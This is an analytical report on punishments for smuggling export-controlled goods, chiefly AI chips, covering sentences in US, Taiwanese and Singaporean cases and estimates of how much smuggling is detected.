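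Milan Dimitrov worked for a Bulgarian company that his father, Dimitar, had co-founded to get American circuits to Russia. It shipped six wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, for about $497,000. Greece extradited Milan in 2024, and his father remains a fugitive. A judge in Austin sentenced Milan to the 38 months he had already spent in custody, according to the Justice Department's *Bulgarian National Sentenced in Austin*. A well-behaved prisoner serves about that long on a 45-month sentence. The sentence may be weak evidence of what the judge thought the crime deserved, since a shorter one could not have undone the time Milan had already served.

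Most of the remaining cases involve aviation. Oleg Patsulya received 70 months for a scheme to send aircraft parts to Russia and launder the money, and Vasilii Besedin received two years (Justice Department, *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*). Sergey Nechaev received 41 months for trying to illegally export aircraft to Russia (Justice Department, *Russian-U.S. National Sentenced for Attempting to Illegally Export Aircraft to Russia*, 2026). Sanjay Kaushik, from Delhi, received 30 months for conspiring to illegally export aviation components bought in Oregon (Justice Department, *Delhi, India Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Aviation Components*).

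Three more people went to prison over KanRus, a Kansas company that supplied aircraft electronics. Its former vice president, Douglas Robertson, received 32 months in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former Kansas business executive and Latvian broker sentenced to prison*. The owner, Cyril Buyanovsky, later received 18 months and agreed to forfeit $50,000 and equipment worth more than $450,000, according to AVweb's *Kansas Avionics Company Owner Sentenced Over Russian Exports*. Natalya Mazulina, a freight company's western regional manager, received 18 months for helping to ship oil and gas equipment, according to the Justice Department's *Manager of U.S. Freight Forwarding Company Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison*.

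A dash in the table means that the detail is unknown or that there was none.

| Defendant | Goods and destination | Value | Plea or trial | Months in prison | Fine or forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Chi Shih | Microwave chips, China | — | Trial | 63, later 85 | $300,000 fine |
| Kiet Mai | Same scheme | — | Plea | 0 (probation) | $5,000 fine |
| Shenghua Wen | Firearms and detection equipment, North Korea | About $2m received | Plea | 96 | — |
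| Bence Horvath | 200 radios, Russia (stopped) | — | Plea | 31 | $5,000 fine |
| Oleg Nayandin | Telecoms equipment and electronics, Russia | Millions of dollars | — | 36 | $125,000 fine on his company |
| Vitaliy Borisenko | Same scheme | Millions of dollars | — | 12 | — |
| Milan Dimitrov | Six chip wafers, Russia | $497,000 | Plea | 38 (time served) | — |
| Oleg Patsulya | Aircraft parts, Russia | — | Plea | 70 | — |
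| Vasilii Besedin | Same scheme | — | — | 24 | — |
| Douglas Robertson | Avionics, Russia | — | Plea | 32 | — |
| Oleg Chistyakov | Same scheme | — | — | 28 | — |
| Cyril Buyanovsky | Same scheme | — | Plea | 18 | Over $450,000 of equipment and $50,000 forfeited |
| Sergey Nechaev | Aircraft, Russia (attempted) | — | Plea | 41 | — |
| Sanjay Kaushik | Aviation components, Russia | — | — | 30 | — |
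| Natalya Mazulina | Oil and gas equipment, Russia | — | — | 18 | — |

### Why the list makes judges look harsher than they are

The 15 sentences average 37 months, counting Mai's probation as zero and Shih's term as 85 months. The official average has been much lower, at 20 months in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense FY20*, 17 in its *National Defense FY21*, 18 in its *National Defense FY22*, 16 in fiscal 2024 and 23 in fiscal 2025.

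The list comes almost entirely from press releases. Prosecutors choose what to announce, and a long sentence makes a better warning than probation. Mai's probation, for example, appears only in one sentence near the end of the announcement about Shih. The list may also omit defendants who help the government, because courts sometimes seal their papers and prosecutors have little reason to advertise leniency.

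The list is also heavily weighted towards Russia, which accounts for 12 of the cases. During the war in Ukraine, judges may punish smuggling aircraft parts to Russia more severely than they would punish smuggling servers to a Chinese data centre, so these cases are an imperfect guide to the sentence a chip smuggler can expect.

The official averages are based on very few defendants. Of more than 66,000 federal defendants in fiscal 2025, judges sentenced only 18 mainly under the export-control guideline, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook*, so one long term moves the average a good deal. If one of the 18 received 96 months, as Wen did that August, the other 17 averaged about 19 months.

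The 2025 figures for the Commission's broader category, national defence offences, are nearly useless for studying smuggling sentences. The category doubled to 517 cases after the government designated parts of the Mexican border as National Defense Areas and prosecuted people who crossed there illegally.

### How often judges go below the guideline range

On the best available figures, judges nearly always sentence below the guideline range. In *Statement of Deirdre D. von Dornum* (2024), von Dornum, a federal public defender, analysed the US Sentencing Commission's records for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Of the 65 people whose score started at level 26, the higher of the two starting levels, about 89 per cent received less than the guideline range. Their sentences averaged 17.6 months, nearly 63 per cent below the bottom of their ranges.

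She was arguing against a change that might have put more defendants at level 26, so she had a reason to stress how often judges find that level too harsh. But her data came from the Commission itself, and newer figures show a similar pattern. Of 17 people with complete records in fiscal 2025, only three received a sentence within the range, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Five received less because they had helped prosecutors, and two received less for other reasons the manual recognised. In the remaining seven cases, the judge used the general power to depart from the advisory range. The Commission's table doesn't give the direction of those departures, but upward ones are rare. At least seven of the 17 therefore received less than the range, and 14 did if all seven of those departures were downward.

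A chip smuggler with no record who pleads guilty would get about 14 months if the judge cut 63 per cent from the bottom of the sentencing range. The Los Angeles defendant's sentence of a year and a day is therefore roughly what judges have been giving other export defendants.

The ranges for Hsu in Houston and for Sun and Lui in the larger cases are therefore probably too high as predictions. Cooperation may lower their sentences further. Nearly 30 per cent of export-control defendants in fiscal 2025 received a reduction for helping prosecutors, compared with 9 per cent of all federal defendants. But few of the people in these statistics had moved close to $50 million worth of goods, and a judge may be less willing to cut the sentence of someone who had.

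### Fines

Fines are uncommon and usually small. About 17 per cent of people sentenced for national defence offences in fiscal 2025 were fined, and the median fine was $500. The border cases distort this figure as well. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials in Each Circuit and District* lists 54 people who received a fine and neither prison nor probation. A fine alone would be an unusual sentence for a smuggler, so most of these people had probably crossed the border. Three of the 15 defendants in the table are known to have been fined, and two of them paid $5,000 each.

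Established companies pay much larger penalties. Cadence Design Systems agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university under an alias. The sales came to $45.3 million (Bacic, *American Leader in Semiconductor Design Agrees To Pay $140M*, 2025). The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil ones more than $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other (Justice Department, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*). Cadence's net total was more than $140.6 million (Justice Department, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc*, 2025), about three times the sales, even after a 20 per cent discount on the maximum criminal fine. It was also more than 200 times the combined fines of everyone sentenced for a national defence offence in fiscal 2025, which came to $677,150.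 Eleview, a small company that had also exported millions of dollars' worth of goods, paid $125,000. The difference probably depends a lot on what each company could afford, and most chip-smuggling firms are more like Eleview than Cadence.

### What makes a sentence longer

A defendant's role seems to matter more than anything else in the table. Besedin received about a third of Patsulya's term, and Borisenko a third of Nayandin's. Mai avoided prison, while Shih received more than five years. KanRus is the exception, since its owner received a shorter sentence than his vice president or the Latvian broker, Oleg Chistyakov. An early plea or help to prosecutors could explain that, and the owner's age, 63, may also have counted.

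Three sentences for smuggling firearms or ammunition fall within the range of those for aircraft parts and radios. Manfred Gruber received 18 months in August 2026 for conspiring to export American ammunition that was used in the war against Ukraine, according to the Justice Department's *Arms Dealer Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Export American Made Ammunition* (2026). Sergei Zharnovnikov received 39 months for sending Russia more than $1.5 million worth of firearms and ammunition, according to the Justice Department's *International Arms Dealer Sentenced to 39 Months’ Imprisonment*. On 4 December 2026 a judge gave Jean Robert Casimir four years for exporting at least 140 firearms to Haiti, where investigators linked two of them to a gang leader, according to STL.News' *Haiti Firearms Trafficking* (2026).

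On average, people who illegally exported arms received sentences seven to 12 months longer than people who broke other export controls in fiscal 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, but only one month longer in 2025. The comparison is rough because many arms cases come from districts along the Mexican border, where a typical defendant may be a courier with a few guns in a car.

Wen's 96-month sentence is twice as long as Casimir's, so guns alone probably don't explain it. Wen took orders from North Korean officials and also pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of their government. Nobody has publicly accused the defendants in the American chip cases of acting as illegal agents of a foreign government. An FBI official alleges sales to the Chinese government in the Earthmade case, but selling to a government is less serious than working under its direction. Shih's intended customer was state-owned,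 but his sentence was shorter than Wen's.

It is hard to tell how much going to trial lengthens a sentence, because few defendants do it. In fiscal 2025, eight of 499 national defence defendants went to trial. Shih is the only person in the table known to have done so, and his jury also convicted him on 15 other counts, including mail fraud and false tax returns, so the trial alone can't explain his long sentence. Under the guidelines, pleading guilty lowers the sentencing range by a little over a quarter at most.

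The starting level can make a bigger difference. Von Dornum found that 21 of the 86 people sentenced under the export-control guideline between 2018 and 2022 started at level 14 instead of 26. The two levels were disputed in the case of a man named Komoroski, who had exported two rifle scopes to Russia. The Commerce Control List restricted the scopes for "crime control", a category meant to protect human rights. Prosecutors argued that every export control serves national security. The defence replied that, under that reasoning, a person who shipped horses abroad by sea without a licence would start at level 26, and the judge agreed that this made little sense.

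Komoroski may help chip defendants, since Commerce regulations attribute "regional stability" controls, the kind cited for AI chips, to foreign policy, as they do crime control. But it was one trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other courts, and Shih lost a similar argument on appeal. The appeals court also rejected his attempt to describe the crime as a record-keeping offence, according to Justia's *USA V. SHIH* (2024).

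### Whether a bigger shipment means a longer sentence

The value of the goods seems to have little effect on sentences. According to the *Khademi sentencing memo*, prosecutors and the defence agreed on offence level 26 for a man who had arranged shipments worth just over $145,000 for organisations linked to Iran's nuclear programme. Sentencing guidelines recommend more than five years in prison at that level. Zharnovnikov's guns were worth three times as much as Dimitrov's wafers, but the two men's prison terms differ by a month. Horvath received 31 months although none of his radios reached Russia.

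Ignoring quantity at sentencing is reasonable for many military goods, such as Dimitrov's wafers, but makes less sense for a warehouse full of AI servers. A satellite or missile may need only a few radiation-hardened circuits, so their price is a poor measure of the harm they can do. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so the price of a shipment is a fair guide to how much computing power it supplies, which the controls are meant to limit.

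Dimitrov spent a month in custody for roughly every $13,000 worth of goods. At that rate, the sentence for the $50 million worth of chips that Hsu's company allegedly got to China would be more than 300 years. Hsu's guideline range starts at 37 months, one month less than Dimitrov served.

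## Prosecutions in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people in a case about 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. The prosecutors want five years in prison for four of the defendants. In Singapore, five people and six companies face charges over servers that went to Malaysia, and the police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million). No verdict in either case was publicly known by early December 2026.

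Many people who divert chips live outside the United States and may never stand trial there. For them, the penalties in their own countries could matter more than the 20-year maximum sentence under American law.

### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors issued their statement on the charges on 24 August, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Accounts that date the charges to September may be relying on OECD's *Nvidia and Supermicro Executives Charged in AI Chip Smuggling Scheme to China* (2026), an AI incident log entry dated 1 September. Eight people are charged with breach of trust and forgery over the exports. A ninth person, who runs an electronics company, is accused only over the false invoices to Albatron, the dealer that advanced the purchase money.

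Nvidia had approved the buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, as a customer. An order of that size also required a site inspection, so in September 2025 an Nvidia manager and others took unsuspecting colleagues to a data centre that Flying Tiger claimed to be renting. The company allegedly passed off a price quotation as its lease, and the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. (The manager, surnamed Chang, is not Steven Chang, the fugitive in the New York case.)

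The first 66 servers left Taiwan in January and February 2026, 16 of them directly for China. Another eight went through Japan and reached Hong Kong in April. When the last 56 were about to leave, customs officers became suspicious and asked for a Taiwanese export licence. The customs agent allegedly applied for one with documents pasted together from Super Micro's website, 聯合新聞網 reports. Coast guard officers had also found his false export papers while investigating a drug-smuggling case.

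Investigators made their first searches on 20 May. The indictment came seven months after the first shipment, which is fast for this kind of case. In the Earthmade case, American agents made an arrest 33 months after one of the orders.

Breach of trust means harming someone whose affairs one has a duty to look after. Prosecutors argue that the alleged victims, Nvidia and Super Micro, suffered damage to their reputations and share prices, and that extra inspections of their exports delayed deliveries and left them owing compensation to customers. The defence can reply that Super Micro also sold 130 servers.

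Prosecutors may have chosen breach of trust charges because Taiwan's trade law seems to reserve its criminal penalties for exports to restricted destinations, and China isn't a restricted destination for most goods. They didn't use the Smuggling Penalty Act either. That law allows up to seven years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million (about $95,000) for smuggling controlled articles, and prosecutors in Kaohsiung have used it against men accused of bringing in 154 cats, according to Taipei Times' *Nine indicted in controversial cat smuggling case* (2021).

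| Defendant | Alleged personal gain | Sentence sought |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia distribution manager | None announced | 5 years |
| First Super Micro sales manager | Bonus of about $63,000 | 5 years |
| Second Super Micro sales manager | Bonus of about $84,000 | 5 years |
| Head of a trading company | None announced | 5 years |
| President of Flying Tiger | Possibly a share of $21.2m | 3 years |
| Project manager at the data centre | None announced | 3 years |
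| Customs agent | None announced | 18 months |
| Chief executive of Albatron | Bonus of about $5,000 | Leniency |

Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as five years. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* reports that prosecutors want up to six years, but 聯合新聞網 also gives five. Prosecutors said they asked for the maximum because of the four defendants' poor attitude after the offence. Albatron's chief executive confessed and cooperated.

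The first Super Micro manager, Albatron's chief executive and the ninth defendant also face a charge of aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's securities law for allegedly taking NT$39 million (about $1.2 million) from Albatron, a listed Taiwanese company. The charge carries three to ten years in prison, and its maximum is twice the maximum sentence for sending 74 servers to China.

### The 74 servers compared with the fine

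The 74 servers were worth about $47 million in China at the prices of the time, which were about $0.59 million each last winter and $1 million each in April. TNW (2026) puts the Chinese price at around $1 million each, which would make the total $74 million. If the ring paid $500,000 a server, its alleged gain of $21.2 million implies that the servers sold for about $58 million.

The maximum fine for breach of trust in Taiwan's Criminal Code is NT$500,000 (about $16,000), less than 6 per cent of the alleged gain on a single server. However, the code lets a judge raise the fine above the maximum, up to the amount the offender gained, and confiscate the proceeds or their equivalent value. A court can order confiscation even if it can't try the offender, which could apply to the head of Flying Tiger, who is still wanted. Focus Taiwan attributes the whole $21.2 million to him, while 聯合新聞網 attributes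 it to him and the company's president together.

The authorities hold the 56 remaining servers, worth roughly $30 million, but are not publicly known to have seized the $21.2 million. If Albatron's money paid for the servers, Albatron may have a claim to them, and the ring may have lost little when they were seized.

If the two Flying Tiger men split the $21.2 million equally and the president served the full three years, he would have gained about $9,700 for each day in prison, assuming he kept the money. The Super Micro manager with the larger bonus would have gained $46 a day over five years, less than most office workers in Taipei earn, unless the manager also received a share of the proceeds. The penalties prosecutors are seeking should deter an employee who understands them, but they would do much less to deter the people who own the servers.

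### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so sending a server on to China isn't an offence there merely because it breaks American law, but lying to the supplier is an offence. Prosecutors allege that officers of the Aperia Group, three related companies, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore's government said in March 2025 that it didn't know whether they had stayed there. Prosecutors may not need to establish where the servers ended up to prove the fraud charges.

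In February 2025, Singapore police charged Alan Wei, Aperia's chief executive, Aaron Woon, its head of sales, and Li Ming, who controlled a separate company. The case involved an estimated $390 million, according to Malay Mail (2025). The police charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's finance chief, in April 2026. In July they added charges and also charged four companies, according to Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

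Police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November 2026 (The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* gives the 12th). Two companies he helped run allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia when they had reason to know that the machines were the proceeds of fraud. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* puts the servers' value at more than $100 million. If the total was close to that, they averaged about $110,000 each, well under half of what Earthmade paid per server in January 2024. Many of them therefore probably had older chips, fewer chips or no Nvidia chips.

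| Defendant | Charges | Alleged criminal benefits | Longest term per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering | About S$41m | 20 years |
| Jenny Lim | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | About S$1m | 20 years |
| Aaron Woon | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | About S$1m | 20 years |
| Li Ming | 2 fraud, 3 others | None announced | 20 years |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 money laundering | 917 servers | 10 years |

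The 20-year maximum is the same as under ECRA, though a Singapore District Court can normally impose no more than ten years for one offence. But a Singapore judge who imprisons someone for three or more offences at one trial must make at least two of the terms run consecutively, whereas American judges usually let them overlap.

Shi could also be fined up to S$500,000 on each charge. His two companies could be fined up to S$1 million a charge or twice the criminal benefits, whichever is higher, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). If a court counted the servers themselves as the benefits, the fines could exceed $200 million, but the companies may have far less than that.

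The alleged benefits to Wei, Lim and Woon total about S$43 million ($33 million), or 8 to 9 per cent of $390 million. If that is profit from the same sales, Aperia's officers made a somewhat higher margin than the 5 per cent guessed above for Hsu and Lui.

The authorities may still be able to recover much of the money. Wei allegedly put more than S$38 million of it into the S$55 million house, and the police have also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. The property under restraint is worth more than the three officers' alleged benefits, which isn't true of any of the American smuggling rings as far as is known. Wei can't sell the house, but a court would have to convict him and order confiscation before the state could take it. Any mortgage lender would probably be paid before the state.

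Wei and the Aperia companies contest all the charges. Their lawyers say the authorities should take "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The first three defendants have been on bail of S$600,000 to S$1 million, and Shi must wear an electronic tag. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. Twenty-one months after the first charges, no trial date for the others is publicly known.

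### Malaysia

Several of the alleged routes run through Malaysia, including those in the ALX, Earthmade and Aperia cases. It is unclear whether a Malaysian court has convicted anyone for diverting AI chips.

Malaysia's main law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, sets prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit for exporting strategic goods without a permit. In July 2025 the trade ministry announced that exporting advanced American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would require a permit and 30 days' notice. Most of the alleged shipments in those three cases took place before that announcement. Malaysian prosecutors might therefore have to rely on charges of false declaration or fraud, as prosecutors in Singapore have done.

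### Why buyers and financiers in China are hard to punish

ECRA also covers buyers and financiers, so a Chinese company that orders smuggled servers could in principle face the same charge as the person who ships them. But buying the servers is legal in China, and China doesn't extradite its own citizens. American investigators also can't search offices or compel testimony there, so a charge may be hard to prove.

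Suspects risk arrest once they leave China. Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at Vancouver airport in 2018 at the request of the United States. She spent nearly three years in Canada before a deal with prosecutors let her go home. A chip buyer who knows of an indictment can avoid arrest by staying in China, a hardship for someone with business or family abroad but a far smaller one than a prison term.

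Even in a friendly country, a suspect may leave without being charged. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, since 2024, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a check there while Alice Huang, who had run the company, was present. Singapore's police, who were running their own inquiry into false declarations, interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

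Eight months later, Singapore's authorities concluded that there was too little evidence of an offence in those declarations. They warned Huang for giving inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from coming back, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). No American charge against her is publicly known, and American officials may not have had enough evidence either. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI produced little. Six other people remain under investigation, and none has been in Singapore since February 2025.

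Some American penalties don't require an arrest. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American goods and usually don't get one. This adds little for advanced AI chips, because selling them to China already requires a licence. Listing does hurt a manufacturer that depends on ordinary American parts and software, but a trading company can reopen under another name.

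Where the Treasury has legal grounds for sanctions, it can go further by freezing a target's property within American jurisdiction and forbidding Americans to deal with the target. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, so the target also finds it hard to pay or get paid in dollars. A buyer who uses yuan would be less affected. USDT offers only partial protection because its issuer, Tether, can freeze tokens and has done so for American investigators.

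U.S. prosecutors can also reach some criminal proceeds held in foreign banks. If the foreign bank has an account at an American bank, federal law lets prosecutors seize an equal sum from that account and leaves the foreign bank to recover the money from its customer. Prosecutors use this power sparingly, partly because it can set off a dispute with another government. Using it against a large Chinese bank would be a drastic response to the smuggling of a few dozen servers.

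Suppliers can stop selling to a customer without a court ruling. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, weeks after investigators asked for its sales records.

### When someone else can take the job

If the organiser is safe in China, prison for a recruit in Taiwan or Texas affects the organiser mainly through the price of finding the next one. Suppose a recruit would pay $1 million to avoid a year in prison, and expects a 10 per cent chance of going there over a run of ten servers. The organiser has to offer an extra $100,000 to make the risk worthwhile, or $10,000 a server. In late 2025 that would have been a ninth of the $90,000 premium. It is 1 per cent or less of the net profit that the December 2026 quotes imply. (The recruit's numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion at today's prices.)

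Recruits who don't know what they are carrying, like the man who brought two servers from Japan, won't even ask for the extra money.

The Keelung scheme needed a company on Nvidia's list of approved customers and an Nvidia manager willing to vouch for the inspection, both much harder to replace than a courier. There are few of either, and once Nvidia learns how they got an order through, it can change its checks. A long prison sentence for an insider may therefore slow the trade more than the same sentence for a customs agent, whose work many others could do. It also gives other insiders a reason to refuse, or at least to demand much more than an $84,000 bonus.

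## The odds of being caught and the expected cost of smuggling

The chips that authorities are known to have stopped in 2025 equal about 1 per cent of the number that probably reached China that year. Criminal charges cover more, perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. At the prices quoted in December 2026, someone who finances B300 servers and whose only risk is losing the machines could lose more than half of them and still make a profit.

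Nobody knows the true size of the trade, so both shares are rough estimates. The break-even rates and the values placed on a year of freedom are illustrations based on a given set of assumptions, not predictions of what any smuggler will do.

### How many chips reach China

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

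Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. According to the CNAS summary, the model has two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. On the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large numbers of chips from server makers, and divert some of them. Grunewald and Fist used press reports as a guide to estimate how many sellers or front companies there were and how many chips each moved in a year.

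They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake. The median estimate has changed a lot with new evidence. In October 2023, the same researchers thought there was only a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), covers chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computing power, combined two methods. The first added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, then scaled up the sum to account for unnoticed cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to handle. The combined median was 660,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure that counts a faster chip as more than one H100.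 In actual chips, the median was 466,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

The two estimates for 2024 are close, but that is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

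Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If smuggled AI servers accounted for the whole $3.2 billion gap, at about $30,000 a chip, roughly 107,000 chips would have passed through Malaysia, nearly a quarter of Epoch's total.

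The highest recent figure comes from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, who said in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that this would be between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips, depending on the model. The conversion is a guess because SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count.

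An Nvidia spokesperson said that recent court cases showed diversion of less than half of one per cent of controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. But court cases include only detected smuggling. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 4 per cent of planned American output in 2026, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Both figures could be roughly right if about one smuggled chip in eight ends up in a court case.

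### Shipments stopped

The odds of losing a shipment and the odds of going to prison need separate estimates because seizure and arrest don't always happen together. Hsu lost a shipment in the Atlanta seizure but stayed free, while Lui was arrested in the Earthmade case years after the goods had arrived.

In 2025 American agents seized more than $50 million worth of property in the Houston investigation. That would buy about 2,200 chips at the $23,000 each that Hsu agreed to pay for his second order. The Tampa case adds 50 H200s and ten supercomputers, which held perhaps 80 more chips. The total is about 2,300 chips, or 0.8 per cent of Epoch's median estimate of the number that smugglers sent or tried to send that year. Across Epoch's range, the share is between 0.3 and 2 per cent.

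This counts only seizures that became public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 232 seizures in fiscal 2025 for all kinds of goods, including guns and aircraft parts. If every one had been a chip shipment as large as the one in Atlanta, which held up to 256 chips, agents would have stopped about 59,000 chips, less than a fifth of the traffic.

The cases that reached court give a higher figure. In the American and Taiwanese prosecutions, authorities stopped roughly 2,750 chips, while about 29,000 allegedly got to China. That is an interception rate of 9 per cent, or 3 per cent if all $2.5 billion of Company-1's servers went to China. These rates are probably too high for the trade as a whole, since prosecutions often start with a seizure. The chance that a single shipment is intercepted is therefore plausibly between 1 and 9 per cent.

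### Schemes charged

Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can look through old invoices and messages. The next table compares the chips in criminal cases with Epoch's totals for the same years. It includes the Singapore servers and converts Earthmade's 2024 receipts into a number of chips at $35,000 each.

| Chips in criminal cases | Number | Share of Epoch's median | Share across Epoch's range |
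|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, without Super Micro | 22,000 | 13% | 5–33% |
| 2024–25, with $510m of Super Micro servers | 41,000 | 9% | 4–19% |
| 2024–25, with $2.5bn of Super Micro servers | 104,000 | 22% | 10–49% |

If these allegations are true and the Singapore servers went on to China, the low end of the CNAS range, 10,000 chips, is too low, because the alleged cases already total 22,000. But Epoch counts the Singapore servers as 15,600 H100s, and many of those servers may have held older chips or none.

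The table is also partly circular. To scale up the alleged diversions, Epoch had to assume that the public knew of only a fraction of them, with a median of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing the known cases by the resulting total partly gives back that assumption. The count of Chinese sellers doesn't depend on it and gives a similar charged share, 8 per cent with the smaller Super Micro figure and 24 per cent with the larger one.

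The share of smuggling schemes that end in charges is probably lower than the share of smuggled chips involved in those charges. One case accounts for more than three quarters of the total in the bottom row of the table, and large schemes are easier to notice. A trader who moves a few dozen chips a month leaves fewer invoices and needs fewer accomplices.

Discovery doesn't always lead to charges either. The Information has alleged that a network linked to Alice Huang moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips worth $7.5 billion to China, according to DonanımHaber's *Jensen Huang'ın ayrılışında Çin'e kaçırılan milyarlarca dolarlık çiplerin etkisi olabilir*. No criminal charge against her is publicly known. If the allegation is true, the network moved more chips than all the charged schemes combined.

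Several cases came to light partly by luck. The Houston agents found the New Jersey warehouse after a tip from an unpaid informant, The Wire China reports. By then, at least five consignments had passed through New York-area warehouses, where workers relabelled the chips, and had allegedly left for Canada declared as "adapters". The workers took their instructions from a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Any of them could have talked, which makes a ring of that size easier to expose than a single broker.

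### People arrested and convicted

Thirteen people have been charged in the Los Angeles, Tampa, Houston, Super Micro and Earthmade cases. All except Steven Chang, who stayed in Taiwan, have been within reach of American courts. Three have pleaded guilty, if the Los Angeles plea belongs to the ALX case, and only one is known to have been sentenced. There are few convictions mostly because the cases are recent. Federal defendants usually plead guilty eventually, and acquittals are rare.

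For someone living in the United States, the chance of conviction may therefore be nearly as high as the chance that the scheme leads to charges, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent over the scheme's lifetime. For a broker in Shenzhen, the chance of conviction is close to zero. A broker who lives in a third country and travels often is somewhere in between, and 5 per cent is a reasonable illustrative figure.

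Time helps those who escape notice. The government has five years to bring charges under ECRA, and David Peters has asked Congress to extend the limit to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. (A conspiracy charge can reach further back, because the clock normally starts when the conspiracy ends.)

### The investigators

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic. These agents handle every kind of dual-use export. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) puts the average workload at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

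Enforcement funding has grown quickly. In the next table, the figures for 2026 and 2027 come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony the head of BIS gave to a House committee in July. The 2024 figure comes from Grunewald and Fist, and the 2025 figure from The Free Press Journal. The sources may not all count the same costs.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|
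| 2024 | $55m | — |
| 2025 | $87m | — |
| 2026 | $122m | 299 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301m | 669 |

Kessler told the committee that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request would also raise the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Congress had not decided on the request by mid-November, when a Senate committee had just released its funding bills, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

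Officers stationed abroad matter because most diversion happens after the chips have left the United States. In fiscal 2025 they did about 88 per cent of the 1,840 checks that BIS completed on buyers in 73 countries. The bureau had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is roughly 135 checks a year for each officer, which leaves little time to look for dummy servers.

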